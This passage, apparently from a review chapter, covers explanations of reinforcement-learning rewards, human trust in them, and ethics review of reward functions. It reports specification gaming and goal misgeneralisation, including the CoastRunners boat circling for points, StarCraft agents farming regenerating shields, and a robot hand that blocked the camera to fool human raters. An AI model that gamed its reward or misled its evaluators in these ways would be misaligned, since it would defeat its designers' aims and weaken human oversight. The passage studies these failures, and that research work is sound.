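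A reward chart can also leave out a component. In the motorway study by Septon and colleagues, every car lost 3 points for a crash. But the network had only three heads, one for each kind of positive reward, so the chart had no bar for crashes. A crash also ended the drive and cut off all later reward, so the danger would appear as shorter bars for speed, lane changes and the right-hand lane. Someone looking at those bars might conclude that overtaking had little benefit, when the bars were short because of the risk of a crash.

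### Rewards that look different and mean the same

A reward function can also change its appearance completely without changing which behaviour is best. The technique is called potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ to

$$r' = r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose the hospital robot is two steps from a ward, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and 10 points for a delivery. The potential is −10 two steps away, −5 one step away and 0 at the ward:

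| Move | Original reward | Reward with shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Two steps away to one step away | 0 | 0.9 × (−5) + 10 = 5.5 |
| One step away to two steps away | 0 | 0.9 × (−10) + 5 = −4 |
| One step away to the ward | 10 | 10 + 0 + 5 = 15 |

The additions leave the best route unchanged, although someone reading the right-hand column would think that the makers valued approaching the ward for its own sake and disliked retreating. Each step adds a discounted potential that the next step subtracts. As long as the potential is zero wherever a trip ends, this leaves only $-\Phi(s_0)$, the negative of the starting point's potential. The direct trip was worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and is now worth 5.5 + 0.9 × 15 = 19. Every other route from the same starting point gains the same 10 points.

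Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, run this process backwards. Given a reward function that is hard to read, they search for the potential that makes it as simple as possible and show people that version instead. A neural network with weights $\theta$ supplies the potential, and training adjusts it to solve

$$\min_\theta \; J\big(r + \gamma\,\Phi_\theta(s') - \Phi_\theta(s)\big)$$

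where $J$ measures how complicated the result looks. One version of $J$ is the average size of the reward, which favours rewards that are zero almost everywhere. Another is the average change from one step to the next, which favours rewards that vary smoothly. No single measure captures what makes a reward readable, so Jenner and Gleave suggest producing several versions and letting the user choose.

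The test used a 10-by-10 grid with 1 point for reaching a corner. The reward was disguised with several kinds of shaping, including a random one, and the method recovered something close to the original each time. The results were much worse for rewards that a computer had learned. The method made the goal somewhat easier to see in a reward learned from comparisons between examples of behaviour, but the picture was still very noisy. It couldn't recover the true reward from one learned from demonstrations.

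This failure probably means that the learned reward contains real errors, because shaping can't account for the clutter. In a second task, in which a car has to climb a hill, Jenner and Gleave removed much of the clutter from two learned rewards and concluded that what remained probably showed the rewards' mistakes accurately.

Shaping affects reward bars as well. It adds $-\Phi(s)$ to the Q-value of every action in state $s$. Suppose the hospital robot's designers put shaping into the "bump" component, with a potential of −10 at the junction. The bump bars would change from −3.6 for left and 0 for right to 6.4 and 10. The nurse would see a tall positive bar for bumping into people, but the robot would behave as before, and the difference between the two bars would still be 3.6. This is a good reason to show people the differences between actions, as an RDX does, rather than the bars themselves.

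It also makes the Lunar Lander result more worrying than it first seemed. This kind of shaping adds the same amount to every action's value, so it should cancel out of an RDX. But the shaping components dominated the explanations that Juozapaitis and colleagues produced. Either the lander's shaping was not of this harmless kind, or the heads had learned the wrong values.

But "harmless" applies only to the best possible policy. Jenner and Gleave acknowledge that shaping can make a task easier or harder to learn, so two equivalent rewards may produce networks that behave differently.

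### A goal that has no bar

The CoinRun network learned the wrong goal from a reward that was perfectly well written, and the same paper contains three more cases. All of them involve a change between training and testing:

- **Cheese in a maze:** In training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse went to the corner. Training with the cheese scattered over a wider region helped, but the network went on using location until the region was quite large.
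- **Lines and gems:** In training, the reward was for reaching a yellow line. The test offered a red line and a yellow gem, and the network usually went for the gem (89% of 102 trials, leaving out those where the red line was in the way).
- **Keys and chests:** The network earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, and the test had twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the character went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory.

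The keys are the hardest case for reward bars. Keys never earned points, so a decomposed network would have no bar for them. Its only bar would be labelled "chests", and that bar would probably be tall whenever the character went for a key, because a key usually led to a chest in training. A viewer would see a sensible plan to open chests.

In CoinRun, the only bar would be labelled "coin", and it would be tall for moving right even when the coin was far behind the agent. The label describes where the reward came from in training, but the network's prediction may not depend on the coin.

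The paper gives two conditions for this kind of failure. Training has to be varied enough for the network to become competent, and something other than the reward has to coincide with the reward in training but not later. Both are common. The network is likely to end up with the substitute goal if that goal is simpler to learn or comes up more often, as keys do. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly reduced the failures.

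Saying that a network has a goal, rather than a set of habits, takes some care. The researchers compare two explanations of the path it takes, one in which it pursues a goal and one in which it follows a fixed table of responses. They tried this on artificial paths through a 20-by-20 grid. A path that went reliably to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, compared with 7% for one that wandered at random until it met a familiar route. The calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger environments. Behaviour can also fit several goals at once. In one case, it fit both "move right" and "go to the wall" until the wall became permeable.

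Researchers disagree about what this implies for reward in general. Yu and colleagues express the standard view when they write that reward "essentially defines the goal of interest in the task". In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that reward changes the network during training, and that there is no reason to assume the network comes to seek it. In a typical method for training an actor, the reward helps to set how far each update moves the weights towards repeating an action. After training, the updates stop and the network just turns images into actions. If it pursues anything, it pursues whatever those updates happened to strengthen.

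This argument is strong for an actor but weaker for a DQN, which compares predictions of reward every time it acts, although those predictions may depend on the wrong features. Critics have replied that a sufficiently capable system could learn about its own training and come to pursue reward directly, because doing so would score well on every task. The CoinRun and maze results don't test that possibility, since there is no sign that those networks have learned about their own training.

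Looking inside a network may give more direct evidence of its goals. In 2023, Ulisse Mini and colleagues studied a network that had learned to guide a mouse to cheese in mazes, and identified eleven channels that tracked the cheese's position. By changing the activity in those channels, they could partly control where the mouse went. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, by Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025), reported similar results for Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The network's internal activity contained plans for its later moves, and editing a plan changed what the network did. An explanation that passes this kind of test is more likely to be faithful to the network than one that only fits its behaviour. So far the method works on small puzzles whose important features researchers can list in advance, and it requires full access to the network.

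### Checks that could expose a false explanation

The easiest check is to compare the bars with what happens next. For the hospital robot, engineers would record the deliveries and bumps after each choice, discount them and compare the averages with the bars. HRA's components would fail this check. If the reward has no shaping, engineers can tell without collecting data that a positive bar is wrong for something that can only be a penalty.

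A log of ordinary trips contains few left turns at the junction because the robot's policy favors going right, but the explanation for going right depends just as much on the bars for going left. A simulator can provide more left turns by forcing the robot to go left once and then letting its own policy take over. Amitai and colleagues used this procedure of forcing the rejected action to make their comparison videos.

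The left turn's bars of 7.2 for deliveries and −3.6 for bumps imply about 80 deliveries and 20 bumps in 100 simulated trips. Chance would rarely shift the number of bumps by more than 8. If the simulator produced 40 bumps, the true averages would be closer to 5.4 and −7.2, and the explanation would seriously understate the danger. The simulated trips have to run to the end because the bars count all later reward. The simulator also has to model patients' movements realistically.

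For an actor-critic robot, accurate predictions are not enough. Engineers also need situations where the critic's prediction and the actor's habits would lead to different behaviour, as with the permeable wall. In the hospital, they could place a simulated robot just beyond the spot with the critic's highest value and see whether it turns back.

A test for the wrong goal works the same way. If every delivery in training was to a desk at the end of a corridor, engineers can move the desk to the middle. If the robot drives past it while the "delivery" bar stays tall, the bar is mislabelled. Knowing what to move is difficult. The CoinRun researchers had deliberately put every coin beside a wall, so they knew which two things to separate. In a real hospital, the delivery desk might always be found with a certain floor colour, a row of chairs or a particular nurse, and a reviewer would have to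 suspect one of these before testing it.

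## Do reward explanations lead people to trust the network the right amount?

There is no good evidence yet that reward explanations lead people to trust the network the right amount. When Iyer and colleagues introduced object saliency maps in 2018, they hoped that people who understood a system could "properly calibrate their trust" in it, but their experiments measured matching and prediction, not trust. Several later studies measured trust, but most recorded only how much people trusted a system, without checking whether that trust was warranted.

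### Three things called trust

In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See define trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that a system will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, such as letting the robot carry on. Reliance does not always match trust. For example, a dispatcher may distrust the hospital robot and still let it drive because she is too busy to take over.

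Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Too much trust leads to misuse. For example, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

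A questionnaire measures the attitude, and the share of advice that people follow measures reliance. To measure calibration, researchers also need to know when the advice was right. Suppose a dispatcher considers 100 of the robot's choices, of which 80 are right:

| Robot's choice | Dispatcher follows it | Dispatcher overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| Right (80) | 60, correct | 20, disuse |
| Wrong (20) | 10, misuse | 10, correct |

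She makes 70 correct decisions. Two possible explanations might change her behaviour like this:

| | Right choices followed | Wrong choices followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 of 80 (75%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 70 |
| Explanation A | 76 of 80 (95%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 78 |
| Explanation B | 76 of 80 (95%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 92 |

With explanation A, she relies on the robot more and makes more correct decisions, but her decisions improve only because the robot is usually right. She now accepts nearly all of its mistakes, and she would do slightly better by always following it, which would give 80 correct decisions. Explanation B helps her tell the robot's good choices from its bad ones.

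Lee and See call this ability to distinguish levels of capability "resolution". A person can lack it and still trust the robot the right amount on average. If a dispatcher followed a random 80% of the robot's choices, the rate at which she followed it would exactly match its success rate. But she would make only 68 correct decisions out of 100, following 64 right choices and overriding 4 wrong ones.

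Some studies use the word "calibration" more loosely. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) describes a "Trust Calibration Task" in which people rate their trust in a game-playing system from 1 to 5, but the task doesn't compare those ratings with the quality of the system's decisions.

### A scout with a faulty camera

The best evidence that explanations can calibrate trust comes from an experiment in which the successful explanations did not mention reward. In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016), people searched a simulated town with a robot scout. The robot scanned each building and declared it safe or dangerous, and the person then decided whether to put on protective gear. Putting on the gear took time, but entering a dangerous building without it was fatal, and the person had to restart the mission.

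The robot used a model written by the researchers, not a deep RL network, to calculate which declaration had the highest expected reward given its sensor readings.

The analysis covered 140 people, who each completed three missions with one version of the robot. Some had a robot that was always right. Others had one with a faulty camera that missed armed gunmen, which made about one recommendation in six wrong. The robot gave only its verdict, or added either a confidence level (such as 78%) or a report of what each sensor had detected. The results for the faulty robot were:

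| Explanation | Trust rating (1–7) | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.31 | 74.2% | 71.9% |
| Confidence level | 6.15 | 84.6% | 91.9% |
| Sensor readings | 6.07 | 81.5% | 87.0% |

People rated the perfect robot between 6.18 and 6.57, and explanations did not significantly change those ratings. So people who were given explanations trusted the faulty robot almost as much as one that never made a mistake. Judging by the ratings alone, the explanations caused overtrust.

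Their decisions suggest the opposite. Explanations did not significantly change how often people followed the faulty robot, but they did significantly increase the share of correct decisions. The paper doesn't report right and wrong recommendations separately, but its averages allow a rough estimate. A correct decision means either following right advice or rejecting wrong advice. If 16.7% of the advice was wrong in every group, the share of all decisions in which people followed right advice is therefore

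$$\frac{\text{followed} + \text{correct} - 16.7}{2}$$

For people without an explanation, this gives (74.2 + 71.9 − 16.7) / 2 = 64.7, which leaves 9.5 for wrong advice they followed. They followed about 78% of the right advice and 57% of the wrong advice. With confidence levels, people followed about 96% of the right advice and 28% of the wrong advice, and with sensor readings, about 91% and 34%. These estimates are approximate because restarted missions may have changed the share of wrong advice in each group, but the improvement is large.

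The explanations worked because they looked different when the robot was wrong. If the camera missed a gunman, the microphone could still pick up an unfriendly conversation, and the robot reported lower confidence because its sensors disagreed. Wang and colleagues suggest that people may have trusted the faulty robot more because these signals made it more useful, which would be a sensible reason.

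They were more concerned that people who saw only a confidence level also felt they understood how the robot made decisions. These people could not have learned anything about that from a percentage, and they could not have told a technician that the camera was broken.

### When the robot mentioned the consequences

A companion paper, *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (2016), reports the same experiment with another kind of explanation, this time one that involved reward. The robot gave readings from its chemical sensor and camera, but not its microphone. It then described consequences, for example that the building would be dangerous without protective gear and that the gear would slow the person down a little. The wording matches a template that calculates expected reward separately for keeping the teammate alive and for finishing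 quickly, so the explanation is much like two reward bars written as sentences.

With the faulty robot, this explanation changed very little. The average trust rating was 4.28, compared with 4.31 for no explanation, and people made 74.0% of decisions correctly, compared with 71.9%. The researchers point out that someone who suspected the camera still couldn't tell whether to wear the gear. The sentences about consequences couldn't help with this, because the robot calculated expected reward from its own beliefs about the building. If it wrongly classified a building as safe, its forecast of the danger was wrong too.

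The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reward explanations, because this group also lacked the microphone readings. Missing data may also have biased the whole experiment. All 18 people with incomplete data came from the groups that received explanations, so if people who struggled were more likely to drop out, the explanations would look more helpful than they were.

### Comparing predicted reward with actual reward

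In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Druce, Harradon and Tittle based an explanation on how accurately DQNs playing Amidar predicted their rewards. A network could appear to hide from enemies or dodge them skilfully, yet it played significantly worse on average when the researchers removed a single enemy. They wanted viewers to recognise situations that a network couldn't handle well.

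Their display plots two numbers as the game goes on. The first is the value estimate error (VEE), which adds up the gaps between the future reward the network predicts and the future reward it actually collects:

$$\text{VEE} = \sum_{t=N}^{\infty} \left| Q(s_t,a) - V(s_t) \right|$$

Here $N$ is the current step and $V(s_t)$ is the discounted reward that actually follows step $t$. The second number uses the network's internal activity to measure how different the current screen is from the most similar training screen. A short text explains what the two numbers mean, and coloured borders show whether the network would still score well after small changes to the game.

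A measure like this could reveal the error of the hospital robot trained in an empty building, which predicts 9 for a busy corridor where the true average is 3.6. It would take more than one trip, because each trip through the corridor brings either 9 or −18, so even a perfect forecast of 3.6 never matches the result of a single trip. The measure also can't be calculated until the game or trip is over, so a dispatcher could not use this version to decide whether to intervene.

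Eighteen people watched three networks play, either with or without the explanation. Those with the explanation rated their trust at 3.32 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.6 for the others. The abstract reports this increase as statistically significant, but the results section reports that it was not (p = .058). That p-value fits a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about .12. People rated the interface with explanations as significantly more useful and easier to use.

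Higher trust may not have been a good result. The explanation was meant to show that the networks were brittle, so someone who understood it might reasonably have trusted them less. The trust score also mixed different things, including whether the network played well, whether people could judge when to trust it, and whether they trusted the interface.

Participants also looked at still images of the game and predicted how well each network would do. This was the closest the study came to testing calibration, and the explanation made little difference. Although the explanation concerned reward, the study provides no evidence that it raised trust only when trust was warranted.

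### Advice for taxi drivers

*ADESSE* (2024), by Schleibaum, Feng and colleagues, put 28 people in much the same position as the dispatcher. Each played a taxi driver in a simulated city. One network predicted where passengers would appear, and a deep RL network used those predictions to recommend each move. The player could follow the recommendation or go elsewhere.

The explanation lists the main influences on the predicted demand and shows a map of demand and supply. An arrow in each square shows the move the network would recommend there. The arrow is darker when the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values is larger, the same measure that HIGHLIGHTS uses. The shading therefore depends on predicted reward, but the player never sees how much reward a move should bring or where it would come from.

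Each participant played twelve steps with this explanation and twelve with saliency maps made by an older method. They rated the new explanation higher on all seven questions, including whether it showed how reliable and trustworthy the adviser was, and chose their moves about a quarter faster with it. On average, they earned 98.18 points with the new explanation and 90.18 with the saliency maps, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = .0796).

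Nobody played without an explanation, so the study can't show whether either kind was better than the recommendation alone. Schleibaum and colleagues recorded how often people followed the advice but did not report the results or separate good advice from bad. Following the advice more often would not necessarily have been better. The deep RL network averaged 6.85 points per step in the researchers' tests, while the players averaged about 8.2 and 7.5. However, the games may not have been equally difficult.

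### Explanations as a sign of competence

An explanation can also increase trust just by being there. A dispatcher who sees a neat chart may assume that the robot is well made and stop checking its choices. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), by Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, includes this problem in its case against explaining AI systems to end users. It cites experiments in which explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, right or wrong, and another study in which people trusted explanations with no useful information about as much as real ones.

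They also cite a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure. Accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when the clinicians saw a biased AI system's predictions with explanations. But Sarah Jabbour and colleagues' original 2023 paper reports that the same predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations. The explanations failed to protect the clinicians from bad advice but did not cause the harm, so the study is weaker evidence than the first figure suggests.

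None of these experiments tested reward bars, but reward bars seem particularly likely to cause over-reliance. A DQN's bars always favour the chosen action, whether the choice is good or bad. The robot trained in an empty building would show the dispatcher a tall bar for delivery and no bar for bumps even when it was about to drive into a crowd. Two nearly equal totals mean that the network predicts about the same total reward for both actions, but they don't show whether that prediction is reliable.

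The main reply is that an explanation can reduce over-reliance if it looks less convincing when the advice is wrong, as the sensor readings did in the scouting experiment. Sunnie Kim and colleagues found something similar with language models in 2025. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but they relied less on wrong ones when the explanations were inconsistent.

Another remedy is to make people commit to their own judgement before they see the advice. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), Ventura, Katzke and colleagues cite evidence that this reduces over-reliance even when explanations are available. The dispatcher would choose a route first, then compare it with the robot's choice and reward bars. This could work when the robot only occasionally reaches a junction, but not when it makes several decisions a second.

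Afroogh and colleagues would rather have experts test and certify AI systems. They give the example of acetaminophen, which people have used safely for decades although scientists don't fully understand how it works. This seems right for a patient who meets the robot in a corridor and has no time to study a chart. But a certificate shows how well the robot performs in general, and the dispatcher has to decide whether it is making a mistake now.

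### Telling people where the system fails

Developers could also tell people about a system's limits. Ventura and colleagues tested this on 418 adults in the UK, using an AI system that classifies pictures of skin lesions. That system doesn't make a sequence of decisions or predict rewards, so the results may not carry over to a robot.

Each person judged 15 predictions, which came with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a saliency map. Beforehand, one group saw no examples, a second saw examples of confident predictions, a third saw examples of unconfident ones, and a fourth saw both. A fifth group saw both and also learned that slightly rotating or blurring a picture could change the prediction a lot.

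Learning about this weakness had little effect. It changed how people judged individual predictions compared with the group that saw no examples, but not consistently, and it made no clear difference to their answers on a general trust questionnaire. The examples alone did not significantly improve calibration, and the researchers found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases.

People probably couldn't learn from experience here, because only the researchers knew the correct diagnoses. In the scouting experiment, by contrast, people found out whether the robot was right each time they entered a building.

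Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the distance between a person's trust and benchmarks such as the accuracy of the predictions that person saw. For judgements of individual cases, the set of predictions a person saw explained about 31% of the variation in this distance, and the introductions explained only about 3% more. The researchers conclude that people seemed to notice differences in quality between the sets. But much of the 31% could arise because the sets differed in accuracy, which would make the distances vary even if everyone had given every prediction a trust score of 70. The sets explained only 6.4% of the variation in the trust scores themselves.

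A hospital should still tell its dispatchers that a robot was trained in an empty building, but this study gives little reason to expect that the warning alone would lead them to trust the robot the right amount.

### What would justify the early hope

The scouting experiment suggests that transparency can produce appropriate trust, at least when people get a useful warning and see the outcome of each decision. None of these studies shows that reward explanations can do the same. To find out, researchers would need to have people decide whether to override a deep RL robot, with and without reward bars, and count how often they follow its right and wrong choices. Trust ratings would not be enough, especially since Towers and colleagues found that people were overconfident when using reward forecasts, and Septon and colleagues found that satisfaction did not reliably predict performance.

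The answer probably depends on why the robot is wrong. If its predictions are wrong, the bars will be wrong too and may make a bad choice more persuasive. The bars could be more useful when the predictions are accurate but the robot's priorities don't suit the situation. Suppose they show that the robot chose the crowded corridor because speed outweighed the risk of a bump. A dispatcher who knows that the medicine isn't urgent would have a good reason to send the robot the long way round.

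## What can an ethics reviewer learn from the reward, and what must be disclosed?

An ethics reviewer has to judge a robot before it has made most of its choices, and the reward function is one of the few things the reviewer can read at that stage. It shows which results the makers chose to count and how many points they gave each one.

### Who does the reviewing

Different bodies carry out ethics review. If a hospital wanted to try the medicine robot on its wards as research, a research ethics committee would have to approve the trial. If the hospital simply bought the robot, its own managers and safety staff would decide, perhaps after a regulator or an independent assessor had checked the product. Some technology companies also run internal ethics boards or hire outside auditors.

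These bodies look at different things. Under US federal rules, research ethics committees should not weigh the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings. Such a committee would consider the patients who meet the robot during the trial, but not what happens to the hospital if robots later replace most of its porters. Stanford University has tried to fill this gap with a second review, in which researchers who apply for certain grants describe how their work could harm society.

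Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby (2021) argue in *The Societal Implications of Deep Reinforcement Learning* that deep reinforcement learning makes human oversight harder. The usual safeguard is a person who can step in on every decision. That works for a loan application, but a network that manages a building's energy may make too many small adjustments for anyone to check, even afterwards. Its developers could have the system shut down and alert someone when a reading passes a limit, but Whittlestone and her co-authors leave open whether that is enough oversight.

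A network may also keep learning after the committee approves it, so the approval would cover an earlier version of the system. Because the network learns by trial and error, it typically has to make a mistake before it learns to avoid it. Training in a simulator keeps those mistakes away from patients, but the public also sees fewer warning signs before the system comes into use.

A reward can fail to capture what its designers wanted, and even one that captures it perfectly can harm someone else. A social media company that rewards clicks may get more of them by showing people things they enjoy or things that provoke them, and the company earns money either way. Whittlestone and colleagues expect reward functions to favour the people who design them or profit from them, even when everyone means well.

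### Prices in the small print

The hospital robot receives +10 for a delivery and −20 for a bump. This reward covers people waiting for medicine and people the robot might hit, and it makes one bump as bad as losing two deliveries. It leaves out patients the robot frightens, porters who have to step aside and anyone trying to sleep near its motor.

Under these rewards, a robot that hits someone on 30% of its trips and makes a delivery on the rest scores higher than one that never leaves the pharmacy. Ignoring discounting, the first robot averages 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 point per trip, while the second scores 0. A committee could easily approve "−20 for a bump" without working this out.

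Real reward functions contain similar surprises. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) sets out the complete rewards from ten research papers on self-driving cars. One reward subtracts 100 points for hitting a pedestrian, 100 for hitting another vehicle, 100 for overlapping with the pavement, and 50 for hitting something else, such as a tree. Hitting a pedestrian carries the same penalty as denting another car or putting a wheel on the pavement, though a car that hit someone on the pavement would lose 200 points.

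Another paper gives 0.5 points for overtaking and subtracts 10 for a collision, so twenty overtakings make up for one crash. A third, from the team behind the driving simulator CARLA, gives 1 point per metre of progress and subtracts collision damage multiplied by 0.00002. If damage runs from 0 to 1, as Knox and colleagues describe it, the worst possible crash cancels out only 0.02 millimetres of progress. That is so little that the team may have measured damage on another scale. A reviewer can't tell from a formula without units, and would have to ask.

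A reviewer will find it harder to notice a missing term than a strange number. None of the ten rewards has a term for fuel or pollution. Two have no term for collisions, perhaps by oversight or perhaps because another part of the system prevents them. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning in the Context of Autonomous Driving*, name nine publications that leave out passengers' comfort. They also found that the simplest crash penalties penalize a gentle bump and a high-speed collision with a pedestrian equally. The field has no common standard for what a driving reward should contain, so reviewers can't use one to check for missing terms.

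### Eight checks on a reward

Knox and colleagues propose eight checks that need no access to the network. They applied the checks to rewards from 19 publications on self-driving and examined ten of these in detail, mostly with help from the people who wrote them. A reward that fails any of the first four checks is flawed, while failing any of the last four is a warning.

| Check | What to ask | What Knox and colleagues found |
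|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Does the reward pay for a style of driving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane, instead of a result? | 13 of 19 clearly paid for style, and 2 more arguably did |
| 2. Order of preference | Does the better of two trips get the higher score? | 7 of 9 scored a crash above staying parked |
| 3. Tolerance of risk | How often can the car crash before parking scores better? | All 9 tolerated more crashes than a drunk teenage driver would have |
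| 4. Loopholes | Does the reward encourage something bad that the trained network does? | No blatant cases |
| 5. Missing results | Does anything that matters have no term? | No count |
| 6. Double counting | Do two terms measure the same thing, such as collisions and repair costs? | No count |
| 7. Trial and error | Did the designers adjust the reward until the network behaved well? | All 8 teams that described their process had done so |
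| 8. Incomplete description | Does the publication state the reward, the discount factor, the length of a step and what ends a trip? | 9 of 10 left something out |

The first check concerns shaping rewards, the small hints that dominated the lunar lander's decisions. These hints can backfire, as when a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Eight of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely used shaping, and none explained which terms were hints and which were real aims. Only one discussed the drawbacks, noting that its racing car did not take the best line because it always steered back towards the centre of the track.

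For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that never moves. Almost anyone would prefer the car that never moves, but some rewards ranked the crashing car higher. One of these subtracts 0.1 points every tenth of a second, to encourage the car to hurry, and 10 points for a collision. A car stuck behind an obstacle therefore loses a point per second, and after ten seconds it has lost as many points as it would have for hitting the obstacle.

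Trial and error probably explains why the fourth check found so little, since designers would have noticed a car driving in circles and changed the reward. But they tune the reward to one learning method, one length of training and one set of test roads, so nobody knows how it will work elsewhere. A reviewer could ask to see the versions the team rejected, because each one shows something that went wrong.

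### A car that crashes every 250 kilometres

The third check is the most useful for a committee because it turns a penalty into a crash rate. For example, a simple reward might give +1 per kilometre and −200 per crash. Without discounting, a car that crashes every 250 kilometres gains 250 points between crashes and loses 200 at each crash, for a net gain of 50. A parked car gets 0, so the crashing car scores higher, as would any car that averages more than 200 kilometres per crash.

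Human drivers crash far less often. US police recorded about 6.1 million crashes in 2023 over roughly 5.2 trillion kilometres of driving, or one per 850,000 kilometres. Because a crash often involves more than one vehicle, an individual driver has one about every 500,000 kilometres. The car in the example crashes around 2,000 times as often. Police records miss many minor crashes, but even if the true human rate were ten times higher, the car would still crash around 200 times as often.

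The car earns 1 point per kilometre, so driving and parking score the same when the average distance between crashes, in kilometres, equals the crash penalty in points. The penalty would have to be about 500,000 points instead of 200 for parking to score higher than driving whenever a car crashes more often than an average human driver.

Real rewards need a little more work because they also score time, braking and so on. Knox and colleagues find the proportion $p$ of successful trips at which driving and parking score equally, assume that every other trip ends in a crash halfway, and calculate

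$$\text{km per crash} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.5\right) \times \text{length of a trip}$$

The most cautious of the nine rewards was for a car driving through crowds on trips of about 40 metres. A successful trip scores about −31, because the car loses a little for time and acceleration. Staying parked until time runs out scores −120. The penalty for a crash grows with speed, and at the car's average speed a trip that ends in a crash scores about −2,340. (The paper's appendix prints −515.71, which seems to leave out the speed.) Driving and parking therefore score the same on average when about 96% of trips succeed, or about one crash per kilometre.

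None of the nine rewards required the car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, based on Knox and colleagues' rough estimate of how often such drivers crash. Even the most cautious reward allowed the car to crash 2,000 times as often. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where crashing matters less. The estimates also depend on assumptions about speed and trip length, but no reasonable assumption would close a gap that large.

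The trained cars didn't necessarily crash every kilometre. Each crash still loses points, so a network that learned perfectly would avoid crashes whenever it could do so by giving up few points. The check shows which gains would offset a crash under the makers' numbers, and this starts to matter when avoiding a crash means driving more slowly or not setting out in bad weather.

Designers have a reason to keep crash penalties low, since an untrained agent crashes constantly and may learn never to move if each crash brings a large penalty. The simulated walking robot that stood still to avoid falling had this problem. Knox and colleagues suggest writing down the true penalty first, then starting training with a smaller one that rises to the true value as the driving improves. A reviewer could then examine the true penalty separately from the smaller ones used in training.

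Knox and colleagues also suggest writing rewards in money. If a kilometre of travel is worth a dollar, the simple reward above values a crash at $200. Most committee members would see at once that this was wrong, whereas "−200" looks severe. Governments already put a price on small risks of death when they plan roads, and the US Department of Transportation used $11.6 million per life in 2020. A reward with a crash penalty already puts a price on injuries, even though some people will object to pricing them at all, and writing the reward in money lets reviewers see what that price is.

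### The boat that never finished the race

A reward can seem right to a careful reader and still lead to unintended behavior. The best-known case comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, and is one of 26 collected in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026). In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a network to play CoastRunners, with the game's score as the reward. Players earn points by hitting targets along the course, so the researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race.

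The network found a lagoon where three targets reappeared shortly after the boat hit them. It steered the boat in circles there, timing each lap to hit the targets as they came back. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, and it never finished the race. The network scored 20% higher on average than human players.

The boat's network learned exactly what its reward encouraged, so this failure differs from the one in CoinRun, where the reward was fine but the network learned to pursue something else.

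The fifth check might have warned a reviewer, because the score measured targets hit rather than finishing the race. But the reviewer would have needed to know the course to see how much that mattered. The same reward might have worked well on a course with no lagoon, or with targets that stayed down once hit. Dharna and colleagues conclude that nobody can judge a reward function without studying the environment the system will work in.

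Their collection includes a similar case from a benchmark based on the war game StarCraft II, in which networks earned reward for damaging enemy units, including the shields that protect some of them. Because those shields grow back, the networks learned to let the enemies recover and then damage them again instead of finishing them off. Someone who didn't know the game would have seen nothing wrong with "reward for damage".

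Having a person judge the results doesn't solve the problem either. In an early experiment with human feedback, people watched a simulated robot hand through one camera and picked the clips in which it seemed closer to grasping an object. The network learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp.

This suggests that a committee reviewing the hospital robot should read its reward function on the ward. If the robot earned 10 points whenever a nurse opened its drawer, it would earn 20 points for a single delivery when a nurse opened the drawer twice, which is the same problem as in the lagoon example. The committee is more likely to think of this after talking to a nurse than after reading the formula.

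### A report that changes with the system

If reading a reward in advance isn't enough, somebody has to look again after the system is in use. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) propose a document for this purpose in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*. The system's makers would fill it in before release and update it whenever they learn something new about the system or change it. Existing documents such as model cards, which summarise what a trained model does and how well, describe the model at only one moment.

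They filled one in for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and planned to improve with feedback from its users. Meta's team helped. The report has six parts:

1. **System details** covers who runs the system, since when, and whom to contact. Users could report a message or vote on it, but there seemed to be no contact address.
2. **Optimization intent** covers what the system is supposed to achieve and how its makers measure that. The report lists three possible goals: keeping up a conversation, learning from feedback, and some workable mixture of the two within safety limits. It adds that Meta might reinterpret any of them later. The measures include thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and the share of messages on unsafe topics serves as an extra check.
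3. **Institutional interface** covers who is affected and what they can do about it. Users could click on a message to see whether the chatbot had searched the internet, used its memory or detected a sensitive topic. They had no real way to contest an answer beyond voting it down.
4. **Implementation** covers how the reward works. The report describes it as minimising safety risk. The question of how accurately the makers measure the reward has no answer, and neither does the one about technical tricks that strongly affect performance.
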